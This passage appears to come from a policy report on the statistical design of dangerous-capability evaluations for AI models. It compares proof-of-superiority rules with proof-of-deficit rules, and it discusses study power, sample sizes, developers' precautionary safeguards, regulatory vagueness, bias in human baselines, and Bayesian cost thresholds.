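The table gives the probability of taking precautions under each rule, using one-sided tests at the 5% level. The small study has a standard error of 5 points, roughly that of five experts answering 200 questions each under the assumptions in the medical section. The large study has a standard error of 2 points, roughly that of 20 experts answering 1,000 questions each.

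| Model's true lead over experts | Proof of superiority, small study | Proof of superiority, large study | Proof of a 5-point deficit, small study | Proof of a 5-point deficit, large study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 0% | 0% | 74% | 20% |
| 0 points | 5% | 5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| +5 points | 26% | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a rule requires precautions only when a study proves that the model is better than experts, a developer that runs a small study will usually avoid them, even when its model is 5 points better. This gives developers a reason not to pay for larger studies. If the rule instead requires precautions unless a study proves that the model is worse than experts, the same small study will usually trigger them, even when the model is 10 points worse, so developers have a reason to pay for a larger one.

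The second rule can require large trials. In biology, a trial would need about 435 people per group to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%, and few developers could repeat that for every release. A strict rule would then mean taking precautions by default. That may be acceptable for minor precautions, such as filtering dangerous questions, but not for drastic ones, such as withholding the model.

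Some developers have already applied stricter safeguards without establishing that a model had reached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about biology for its ChatGPT agent two months later.

Official requirements include few statistical details. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for scientifically rigorous, valid and reproducible evaluations and a safety margin for uncertainty, but it sets no numerical sample size, power or margin. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks likewise describe dangerous abilities in words and leave the required precision to the company's judgement. A developer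 could follow such rules and still use a test that had little chance of detecting a dangerous ability.

### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Some would object that validity matters more than power, because a precise answer to the wrong question is useless. A larger study can even be more misleading, because it narrows the interval around a biased estimate. Suppose poorly motivated participants make the human baseline 5 points too low. The 95% interval still contains the model's true lead about 83% of the time if the standard error is 5 points, but only about 0.1% of the time if a larger study reduces the standard error to 1 point.

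*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR gives little weight to its data on how reliably people complete tasks, because participants had weak incentives to finish long ones. It argues for using the data anyway, because people also fail more often on longer tasks, which a fixed 50% target does not account for. On that basis, it estimates that AI would reach human-level time horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. Paying fewer participants enough to motivate them to finish long tasks might settle which approach is right, but recruiting more with the same weak incentives would not.

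Researchers with a limited budget should therefore usually fix an obvious bias before they add participants. But a valid study still needs a large enough sample. First Proof used unpublished problems, ran the systems itself and had specialists grade anonymous solutions, yet its best result in June was compatible with a success rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

Another objection is that waiting for statistical significance is itself risky, because the 5% threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to take precautions or to go without them. In the 50-question version of the example at the start of the report, the model's lead of 35 to 31 was far from significant. But a Bayesian analysis of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend, ignoring the pairing, gives a probability of about 80% that the model is better. If going without necessary precautions is 10 times as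 bad as taking precautions, it makes sense to take them whenever the probability of needing them exceeds 10%.

This is a good argument for keeping the two uses of a study apart. A company that announces a superhuman model should meet the usual standard of evidence, because a false announcement misleads people and delaying a true one does little harm. A decision about safeguards should depend on the probabilities and the costs. But the costs are hard to estimate, and someone who chooses them after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. Developers and regulators would therefore have to agree on them before the study, as they would on a margin.
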